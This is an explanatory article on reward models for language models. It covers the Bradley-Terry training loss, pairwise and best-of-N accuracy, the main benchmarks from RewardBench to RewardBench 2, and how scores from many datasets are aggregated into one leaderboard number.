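# Benchmarking reward models across many preference datasets and aggregating their scores

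## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to be accurate?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers usually make one by training a language model further on preference data, which consists of records of which answer to a prompt people (or sometimes another model) judged better. The score stands in for human judgement when asking a person each time would cost too much or take too long. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, which they describe as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. It measures how often a reward model's scores agree with the labels in a range of preference datasets and averages the results into one number.

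The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model in training, called the policy, answers a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on the method, writes the quantity to maximise as

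$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward and $\pi$ the policy. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Reward models can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the language model's parameters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also mentions data filtering, in which developers sample many answers, rank them with a reward model and keep the best for further training.

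### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

Each item in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, a chosen response and at least one rejected response. For example, the prompt might be "How long should I boil an egg if I want a runny yolk?" The chosen response might be "About six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water so that it stops cooking." The rejected response might be "Eggs are a popular breakfast. Boil yours for twelve minutes and the yolk will be runny."

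Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, describes an eight-point scale from early work on Anthropic's Claude, which ran from "A much better" to "B much better" and allowed no tie. In practice, almost everyone reduces such answers to chosen and rejected before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Some pairs don't need an annotator. A correct solution to a maths problem is preferred to an incorrect one, and a few lines of code can check whether a response followed an instruction to use only lower-case letters.

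To turn these comparisons into scores, most developers rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and assumes that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so it is convenient to write the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ the probability becomes

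$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the six-minute answer a reward of 1.2 and the twelve-minute answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) = 1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$, so the model predicts that a judge would pick the six-minute answer about 69% of the time. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A reward of 1.2 therefore can't be interpreted by itself, and rewards from two different models are not on a common scale.

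Training looks for the parameters under which the observed choices are most probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook on the subject, derives the loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\right)$$

Both forms appear in the literature and are the same function. In the egg example, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the two rewards were swapped, the predicted probability of the observed choice would be 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Equal rewards give a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is unrelated to the probability of 0.69 above. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over many pairs, which widens the gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected responses.

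The formula assumes that one number per response is enough to explain people's choices. If annotators tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce all three preferences. Lambert notes that real preferences can form cycles like this when the choice is complex, and that they also shift with time and with the framing of the question. He calls the Bradley-Terry model only a useful approximation.

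### Scalar, implicit and generative reward models

The standard kind of reward model is a scalar reward model. It keeps the body of a language model but replaces the next-word prediction layer with a single linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number.

An implicit reward model is a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits the policy to the preference pairs directly and skips the separate reward model. The reward is still there in the probabilities. For a given reward $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective above is $\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

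$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The comparison then depends only on the factor by which training changed each response's probability. If DPO doubled the probability of the six-minute answer and cut that of the twelve-minute answer by a fifth, then with $\beta = 0.1$ their rewards (without the shared term) are $0.1 \ln 2 \approx 0.07$ and $0.1 \ln 0.8 \approx -0.02$. The six-minute answer therefore scores higher, even if it is still the less probable of the two.

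A language model can rank answers well on a task that it cannot perform. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. On new networks, the models ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but none of the routes they generated were valid.

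A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its judgments of responses. It can be prompted to say which of two responses is better, or to rate a single response on a scale such as 1 to 10. It needs no special output layer, and many developers prompt an existing language model.

### Accuracy and chance

For all three kinds the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define it over a test set $S$ as

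$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) = r(x,y_r)\big] \Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A win counts one, a tie counts one half and a loss counts nothing. Lambert and colleagues count only strict wins. For scalar models the choice hardly matters, since two long decimal numbers seldom coincide, but generative models that rate on a ten-point scale tie often. Take a judge with 140 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses on 200 pairs: its accuracy is 75% under the first rule and 70% under the second.

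Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 count the same as rewards of 9 and −3, although an optimiser that uses the rewards themselves would treat the two cases very differently. This is one reason Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Whether accuracy predicts usefulness in training is a separate empirical question.

Some benchmarks compare one correct response with several wrong ones. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reward model ranks the correct response above all N−1 others. N is four in most of RewardBench 2. When a generative judge gives the correct response and at least one other the same top rating, Malik and colleagues give partial credit: one half if the correct response ties with one other, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie.

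A model that scored responses at random would pick the right one in 50% of pairs but only 25% of sets of four. An accuracy of 60% is therefore weak on pairs but fairly good on sets of four. Malik and colleagues chose sets of four partly to leave more room between random guessing and the scores of good models.

A reward model's pairwise accuracy does not determine its best-of-4 accuracy, which is how often it scores the correct response above all three rivals. If a model wins 90% of the separate comparisons between the correct response and each rival, its best-of-4 accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% if the mistakes come three to a prompt, and 70% if no prompt has more than one.

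Accuracy can also fall well below chance. Lambert and colleagues measured 17.4% for a DPO model called zephyr-7b-gemma on a RewardBench subset of 92 pairs, where the rejected response answers a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. Guessing would very rarely score that low on so many pairs, so the model must have been responding to some feature that was more common in the wrong answers.

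### Why 100% is not always attainable

A reward model's accuracy is how often it agrees with a dataset's labels, and people disagree about labels that record opinions. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for older human-labelled test sets, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree. They took this range from earlier work rather than measuring it. It is best treated as rough, because in their own results several reward models average about 75% over four older test sets, two of which come from the same Anthropic and OpenAI sources.

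Annotator agreement also probably understates the ceiling on accuracy, because a reward model whose choices contain no noise can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair each annotator independently picks the more popular response with probability 0.8. Two annotators then agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs, but a reward model that always favoured the more popular response would match a single annotator's label 80% of the time.

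*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound and concludes that its own model, at 65.68%, has little left to gain. If the experts judged independently, however, the highest possible accuracy at predicting one expert's label is between 71.4% and about 83%, so the model might have about 6 to 17 points left to gain. The low end applies if the disputed pairs are toss-ups, and the high end if all pairs are equally hard.

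The ceiling varies with the subject and the labelling rules. The experts in that study agreed more on law and regulation than on the arts. *DualEval* (2026) checked two reward models against human choices, with ties removed, and both did best on maths. The better one reached 87.5% there, on a sample of only 120 pairs, against roughly 72 to 74% elsewhere. Written criteria and discussion both seem to increase agreement. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement between people who followed a rubric for legal answers, based on a check of 5% of its pairs. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), agreement among the three annotators per task rose from 63% to about 85% after they discussed their differences.

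Another solution is to build pairs in which one response is demonstrably wrong. Much of RewardBench consists of such pairs, such as working code and buggy code, or a correct answer and one with a factual error. A reward model can in principle get a perfect score on these pairs, provided the labels are correct.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on how closely the test data resembles the training data. A test is in-distribution if its pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, typically because developers held some pairs back from training. It is out-of-distribution if its pairs come from a different source, where the prompts, the language models that wrote the responses, the annotators or their instructions may differ. An in-distribution test shows whether the reward model has learned the preferences in its own dataset.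 Out-of-distribution accuracy matters more for most uses, because a policy in training soon produces responses unlike any in the original data.

Different kinds of change from the training data can affect a reward model's accuracy differently. Razin and colleagues trained scalar and implicit reward models from the same six language models on one preference dataset, UltraFeedback. They tested both types on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, on paraphrased or translated versions of those pairs, and on separate maths and coding datasets. The implicit models did worse than the scalar models on the held-out pairs and worse again when only the wording changed. On maths and code, where the subject was new, they did as well as the scalar models or better. The researchers attribute the weakness to the implicit models relying more heavily on the particular words in a response.

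Whether a test is in-distribution depends on the model's training data as much as on the test. Lambert and colleagues point out that UltraRM-13b, which scored well on the older test sets in RewardBench, was trained on the training portions of those datasets, while the Starling reward models were not. The leaderboard lists both kinds of model in the same column without distinguishing them.

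## Which preference datasets are reward models tested on?

Reward models had no dedicated benchmark in 2022 and 2023, so developers measured their accuracy on preference pairs that earlier RLHF projects had held out from training. These pairs usually came from four sources: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, OpenAI's summarisation data, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). The labels in all four record what people preferred. Anthropic's crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two replies. OpenAI's labellers compared summaries of the same post, and for WebGPT they compared answers that a language model had researched with a web browser. SHP consists of Reddit comments and uses Reddit users' votes, rather than hired annotators, to determine which comment is better.

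RewardBench includes most of this material in a category called Prior Sets. The category has 17,154 pairs: 9,000 from the summarisation data, 6,192 from Anthropic's Helpful data, 1,741 from SHP and 221 from HHH, a small Anthropic set on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It leaves out WebGPT. More than half of the pairs are therefore about summarisation, and only the Helpful pairs contain multi-turn conversations. Newer training datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar had no test sets, which was one reason to build a separate benchmark.

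### RewardBench

RewardBench came out in March 2024. Apart from the Prior Sets, it has 2,985 pairs in four categories, and most of the prompts come from existing tests of language models.

The Chat category (358 pairs) is meant to be easy. Its prompts come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of chatbots, and most pairs compare a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with Alpaca 7B's. Chat Hard (456 pairs) contains 37 MT-Bench pairs in which both answers have similar ratings and 419 pairs from LLMBar, a collection designed partly to fool language models acting as judges. In the largest LLMBar subset (134 pairs), the rejected response answers a similar prompt instead of the real one.

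The Safety category has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, the chosen response is a refusal. In the other 250, the prompt is harmless but contains alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and the chosen response answers it. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get only 66% of the pairs right.

Reasoning (1,431 pairs) is mostly code. For each of 164 programming problems in six languages, it pairs a correct program with a buggy one, which makes 984 pairs. The other 447 pairs are maths problems, with a reference solution as the chosen response and a language model's incorrect solution as the rejected one. These labels are fairly reliable, but people wrote all the correct maths solutions, so a reward model could do well on these pairs by recognising whether a person or a language model wrote the solution.

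### RM-Bench and RMB

Four more benchmarks followed in October 2024: RM-Bench, RMB, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and JudgeBench.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can tell content from style. The rejected response contains a deliberately inserted error, often a small one. At the easy level, the correct response is more polished. At the normal level, both responses have the same style, and at the hard level, the incorrect response is more polished. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on generative reward models, lists 1,327 prompts in RM-Bench: 129 on chat, 529 on maths, 228 on code and 441 on safety.

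Accuracy at each of the three levels can reveal what an overall score hides. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a results table in which RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, has an accuracy of 88.6% at the easy level, 67.1% at the normal level and 34.9% at the hard level. It evidently relied on presentation in many cases. The same table includes two DPO models of the same family and size, one trained on Nectar and the other on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Their accuracies are close when style is equal, at 64.3% and 63.0%, but at the hard level the Nectar model falls to 25.4% while the Anthropic-trained model rises to 69.6%. The second model seems to favour plainer answers, which happens to help when the wrong answer is the polished one.

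RMB covers 49 scenarios using prompts from real users. It has one part on helpfulness and another on harmlessness, and measures both pairwise and best-of-N accuracy on each. The best-of-N sets are much harder. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model got 80.8% of the pairs right but only 65.7% of the best-of-N sets for helpfulness, and 74.0% and 61.2% for harmlessness.

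### Human preference and verified correctness

One part of PPE has human preference labels and another has verified correctness labels, so it is convenient for comparing the two.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) takes its human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The researchers sampled 50,000 votes, removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and drew 16,038 pairs of answers from the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people and the answers from 20 language models. About 55% of the prompts are in English, and the others span more than 120 languages.

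For the correctness part, Frick and colleagues used five existing tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (code) and IFEval (following instructions). Four language models each answered up to 500 prompts from every test, 32 times per prompt. Each test's own checking program marked the answers right or wrong, for example by running the code on trial inputs. Frick and colleagues dropped the prompts on which a model's answers were all right or all wrong, and most of those on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right. The final set has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer.

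A preference label records one person's choice between answers, unlike a correctness label, which records the result of a check that should come out the same whoever runs it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

Annotators disagree about correctness almost as often as they disagree about helpfulness. In HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4, Wang and colleagues found that ratings differed by at least two points in 42% of cases for correctness and 43% for helpfulness. People agree more on some other qualities. In a second dataset, MultiPref, annotators were unanimous about harmlessness 87% of the time.

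Correctness labels exist only for questions with checkable answers, and they can't show which of two correct answers a person would rather read. Frick and colleagues also have to assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That is reasonable for code that has to run, but less clearly so when the incorrect answer is a long, careful explanation that ends in a small mistake.

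Reward models can rank differently depending on whether the labels record human preference or correctness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores higher than the smaller Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B on PPE's human preferences, 63.6% to 59.2%. On PPE's correctness part, the smaller model scores higher, 64.1% to 61.9%.

Frick and colleagues describe correctness labels as naturally free of style bias, but their own results cast some doubt on this for code. Their NaiveVerbosityModel baseline, which presumably picks the longer answer, is right on only 31% of the MBPP-Plus pairs. Always picking the shorter answer would then be right on about 69%, more than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges in the same table. The labels may be accurate, but a model could still get many pairs right by length alone.

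JudgeBench also uses correctness labels. It has 620 pairs of answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and both answers in a pair come from the same language model. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o averaged 59.8% accuracy and scored 50.6% on knowledge, which is no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 86.2% at its highest setting. The best scalar model in their main series scored 80.0%.

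### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, and it appeared at ICLR 2026. They wanted prompts that no one had used for testing, because earlier benchmarks mostly borrowed theirs from tests that developers also run on finished language models. If a reward model's score on such a benchmark predicts how well a language model trained with it does on those tests, the shared prompts could be part of the reason.

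About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Malik and colleagues sorted them by quality and topic, partly with classifiers and partly by hand, and found no overlap with twenty widely used tests. They cut an initial pool of about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. (One passage of the paper gives 1,876, but the counts for the six domains add up to 1,865.)

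| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to prefer | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The answer that obeys an exact instruction | Short programs tested each answer |
| Maths | 183 | The correct solution | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check of every item |
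| Safety | 450 | The response that rightly declines | GPT-4o applied written criteria, and people checked half the items |
| Focus | 495 | The answer that stays on the question | People checked the method, but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Any correct answer over any incorrect one | Manual check |

Every item outside Ties has one correct response and three incorrect ones. An item in the instruction domain is a user's question with a rule attached, such as "Answer without the letter u". If that rule is added to the earlier question about boiling an egg, "Boil it for 360 seconds, then cool it in cold water" is correct, but "About six minutes in boiling water" becomes incorrect because "about" and "minutes" each contain a u. All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise it would be unclear whether a poor answer that obeys the rule should beat an excellent one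 that breaks it. For the same reason, the researchers removed rules that ruin almost any answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

Ties works differently because its questions have several correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A good reward model scores all seven above every incorrect answer. It also gives the seven similar scores, so that the gap between the highest and lowest of them is smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect answers.

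The rejected responses in Focus come from a language model that received a slightly altered version of the prompt. For Factuality, the researchers collected ordinary answers and also told language models to insert subtle mistakes. GPT-4o marked each response as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the researchers threw out the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30%. Items whose wrong answers all contained ordinary mistakes were the hardest for reward models. This supports Frick and colleagues' complaint that the artificial errors in earlier benchmarks don't resemble the ones that occur in reward model training.

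The factuality labels deserve less confidence than the maths labels. GPT-4o helped to create them, but when Malik and colleagues tested the same version as a judge, it chose the correct response only 56.8% of the time. Marking one answer as accurate is a different task from picking the best of four, and language models that rate answers one by one often give several the same rating. Still, a gap this large means that the labels depend heavily on how the researchers posed the question.

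In Safety, the correct response is always the one that declines, fully or partly. A reward model that always favoured refusals would do well here, but in the first RewardBench it would get the 250 pairs with harmless prompts wrong. The prompts in Safety come from CoCoNot, an existing dataset on when a language model should decline a request. Malik and colleagues left out categories on which developers disagree, such as questions about subjective matters. Most of the recent language models declined correctly, so they needed older or deliberately unsafe models, and some simple jailbreaks, to get enough bad responses.

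RewardBench 2 draws its responses from 20 language models and some human writers. This variety matters because reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues confirmed this on 977 prompts, where reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked answers from their own model family higher than the other reward models did.

### The leading scores on RewardBench 2

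When RewardBench 2 came out, the best general language models and specialised reward models had similar scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 77.2, just ahead of the scalar model QRM-Gemma-2-27B with 76.7. Precise instruction following was the hardest domain, and Gemini's 55.3% was the best result.

In July 2025 Liu and colleagues reported 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter scalar model, and 86.5 for an experimental version trained on more data. The developers measured both scores themselves. Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison contains no higher score, but its only general language models are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so current language models may well score higher than the Skywork models.

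### Testing on several benchmarks at once

The general test sets differ in size, origin and kind of label:

| Test set | Released | Size | Source of prompts | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Sets in RewardBench | March 2024, from older data | 17,154 pairs | Mainly conversations with crowdworkers and Reddit | Mostly human preference |
| RewardBench, other categories | March 2024 | 2,985 pairs | Mostly existing tests | Mostly known errors or required refusals |
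| RM-Bench | October 2024 | 1,327 prompts | Chat, maths, code and safety tasks | Inserted errors |
| RMB | October 2024 | 49 scenarios | Real users | Judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness |
| PPE, human part | October 2024 | 16,038 pairs | Visitors to Chatbot Arena | Human preference |
| PPE, correctness part | October 2024 | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | Five existing tests | Checking programs |
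| JudgeBench | October 2024 | 620 pairs | Difficult existing tests | Verified correctness |
| RewardBench 2 | June 2025 | 1,865 prompts | Mostly unseen prompts from real users | Mostly correctness, with checks that vary by domain |

Many developers now report results on most of these benchmarks. Liu and colleagues count seven because they treat the two parts of PPE as separate benchmarks. Wang and colleagues use the same set without the original RewardBench. Others still use fewer. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests its generative reward model on only two of the benchmarks in the table, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

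RewardBench and RM-Bench can rank models in opposite orders. In Chen and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8 on RewardBench and 67.3 on RM-Bench, while their own eight-billion-parameter model scores 87.2 and 75.7. Someone worried about polished but wrong answers would choose the smaller model for its higher RM-Bench score, despite its lower score on RewardBench.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable, even for the same model on the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues report a JudgeBench score of 59.7 for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, but Wang and colleagues report 53.2. For InternLM2-20B-Reward on RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues report 72.1, while Xue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both report 68.3. Many neighbouring models in these tables are less than four points apart, so differences this large could change their order.

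### Specialist test sets

Like the research-report sets described earlier, other test sets cover a single subject or skill. By mid-2025 there were sets for other languages, misspelt prompts, web agents and answers based on retrieved documents. *RMGAP* (2026) is broader and tests whether reward models generalise across diverse preferences.

*PRMB* (2026) covers counselling conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The chosen response is the counsellor's reply from the original case, and the rejected one comes from a language model. Three licensed practitioners judged a sample of 200 pairs without a tie option and preferred the counsellor's reply 86%, 92% and 94% of the time. The pairs have the same weakness as RewardBench's maths pairs, because the chosen and rejected responses always come from different kinds of author.

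*LegalRewardBench*, from October 2026, contains 1,331 pairs on Chinese legal tasks. The tasks range from reciting statutes (among 306 pairs on legal knowledge) to drafting indictments (among 124 pairs on writing). About 30 language models wrote the responses. Annotators with legal training wrote scoring criteria for each task, and a program or a language model scored the responses against them. The researchers then formed pairs with a clear difference in score and kept only those where a human annotator agreed with the automatic result. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the cases where lawyers might reasonably disagree.

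Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy, at 86.9%. Showing the models a reference answer raised Claude's accuracy to 91.8% and that of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, from 77.8% to 86.1%. A model with a reference answer can do part of the task by checking against it.

Specialised reward models did worse, and they ranked differently than on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 but got 70.9% of the legal pairs right, while the version built on Qwen3-8B scored 78.2 on RewardBench 2 and got 78.1% of the legal pairs right. A developer choosing between the two by their RewardBench 2 scores would therefore have picked the worse one for Chinese legal work. Qwen's stronger grounding in Chinese might explain the reversal, although the legal benchmark does not separate knowledge of the language from knowledge of the law.

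## How are many accuracies turned into one score?

A benchmark made up of several datasets produces several accuracies for each reward model, but a leaderboard needs a single number to sort by. Benchmark builders nearly always take an average, and the result depends on how much each dataset counts. Suppose there are $D$ datasets, and that dataset $d$ has $n_d$ prompts, on which the reward model's accuracy is $a_d$. The average over prompts (micro-average) and the average over datasets (macro-average) are

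$$A_{\text{prompts}} = \frac{\sum_{d} n_d\, a_d}{\sum_{d} n_d} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{datasets}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} a_d$$

Both are special cases of the general weighted average

$$A_w = \frac{\sum_{d} w_d\, a_d}{\sum_{d} w_d}$$

with $w_d = n_d$ for the average over prompts and $w_d = 1$ for the average over datasets.

The average over prompts estimates how often the reward model would be right on a prompt drawn at random from the pooled data. This is useful if the intended application has a similar mix of prompts, but the size of a dataset often reflects little more than how much data its builders could get. The average over datasets estimates how often the model would be right on a random prompt from a randomly chosen dataset. It would be the accuracy to expect on a new dataset only if the benchmark's datasets were a random sample of the ones that matter, and benchmark builders choose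 theirs deliberately. With other weights, the average estimates accuracy on the mix of tasks the weights describe. For example, a developer who expects 60% of prompts to be about code could give code a weight of 0.6.

Averaging over prompts and averaging over datasets can give different scores on the Prior Sets in RewardBench. A hypothetical reward model might have an accuracy of 70% on the 9,000 summarisation pairs, 65% on the 6,192 Helpful pairs, 75% on the 1,741 SHP pairs and 90% on the 221 HHH pairs. Its accuracy would average 69% over prompts and 75% over datasets. HHH contains 1.3% of the pairs but makes up a quarter of the average over datasets, so one HHH pair counts about 41 times as much as one summarisation pair in that average.

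### RewardBench's scoring rule

Lambert and colleagues use several kinds of average. They calculate the pairwise accuracy on each subset, then a score for each of the five categories, and finally the average of the category scores.

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every prompt counts equally, so large subsets count for more than small ones. For example, Starling-RM-34B gets over 90% on two of the six Chat Hard subsets but only 31.3% on the largest, where the rejected response answers a similar prompt instead of the one given. Its Chat Hard score is 57.2, but it would be 63.0 if the six subsets counted equally.

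The published Safety scores don't quite follow this rule. Two of the five Safety subsets come from XSTest, a test of exaggerated refusals, with 154 prompts that a language model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the top model in the paper, scores 100% and 87.2% on them, respectively. Weighting every prompt equally across all five subsets gives it a Safety score of 90.5, but the paper prints 92.2. Getting 92.2 requires swapping the weights of the two XSTest subsets, and the same swap reproduces all eight Safety scores for which the paper shows subset results. The subset sizes appear to be correct, because 87.2% is exactly 218 out of 250, while no whole number out of 154 gives that percentage.

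The weights were most likely swapped by mistake, and the swap favours reward models that prefer refusals. A model that always preferred them would get 66% of the Safety pairs right but score 79 with the swapped weights. The effect on real models is smaller. For stablelm-2-12b-chat, which often prefers refusals even when the prompt is harmless, the correct weights would lower Safety from 82.6 to 78.1 and the overall score from 77.4 to 76.4.

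In Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues give extra weight to maths so that it counts as much as code. There are 984 code pairs and 447 maths pairs, so each maths pair counts about 2.2 times as much as a code pair. This is the same as taking the mean of the two accuracies. A reward model with 90% on code and 70% on maths would score 80, compared with 83.8 if all pairs counted equally.

For Prior Sets, they take the unweighted mean of the four datasets, because the datasets differ so much in size. The last step is a weighted average of the five categories:

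$$\text{RewardBench} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

The share of the score that each category receives has little to do with its share of the pairs:

| Category | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 1.8% | 22.2% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 2.3% | 22.2% |
| Safety | 740 | 3.7% | 22.2% |
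| Reasoning | 1,431 | 7.1% | 22.2% |
| Prior Sets | 17,154 | 85.2% | 11.1% |

One pair in Chat therefore affects the score about 200 times as much as one summarisation pair. An average over all the prompts would mostly measure agreement with Reddit users, crowdworkers and summary labellers, which is not what the benchmark is for.

Lambert and colleagues give Prior Sets half weight partly because the data is noisy and the tasks aren't clearly defined. Another reason, given in the leaderboard's description on Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, is that Anthropic's data, SHP and the summarisation data all have public training sets. Developers could therefore raise their scores by training on them. The half weight reduces the benefit of doing this but doesn't prevent it. A gain of ten points on Prior Sets adds 1.1 points to the overall score, compared with 2.0 at full weight.

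### Scores with and without Prior Sets

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets. The first four add up to 363.2, and half of 74.3 is 37.15, so its RewardBench score is

$$\frac{363.2 + 37.15}{4.5} = 89.0$$

Later papers usually leave out Prior Sets and report the plain mean of the other four categories. For ArmoRM this is $363.2/4 = 90.8$. Both numbers are called "RewardBench", so a reader who finds 89.0 in one paper and 90.8 in another might think that someone improved the model or tested it differently.

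Leaving out Prior Sets changes some models' scores more than others. If $A_4$ is the mean of the other four categories and $P$ is the Prior Sets score, the overall score changes by $(A_4 - P)/9$. ArmoRM gains 1.8 points. Models trained with DPO tend to do badly on Prior Sets, so they gain more. For example, stablelm-2-12b-chat scores 48.4 on Prior Sets, and its overall score rises from 77.4 to 81.0 when they are left out.

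The original paper already mixes the two versions in its table of generative models. Gemini 1.5 Pro is first with 88.1, the mean of four categories, because it has no Prior Sets score. GPT-4 is second with 84.3, which includes a Prior Sets score of 70.9. Without that score, GPT-4 would have 85.9, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 3.8 points to 2.2.

Some papers from 2026 also swap the sizes of Safety and Reasoning, listing 1,431 pairs in Safety and 740 in Reasoning. The subset counts in the original paper add up to 740 for Safety and 1,431 for Reasoning.

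This mistake doesn't affect the RewardBench score, which weights the two categories equally, but it does affect any average that weights them by size. In such an average, the error is about 23% of the difference between a model's Safety and Reasoning scores. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which is much better at Reasoning, would drop from 79.5 to 76.4, while tulu-2-dpo-70b, which is better at Safety, would rise from 77.3 to 79.5 and overtake it.

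### RewardBench 2 and the Ties metric

RewardBench 2 has a simpler rule. Malik and colleagues calculate a score for each of the six domains and take the unweighted mean. In the current version of their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is first:

$$\frac{84.6 + 66.3 + 77.6 + 96.7 + 98.4 + 81.2}{6} = 84.1$$

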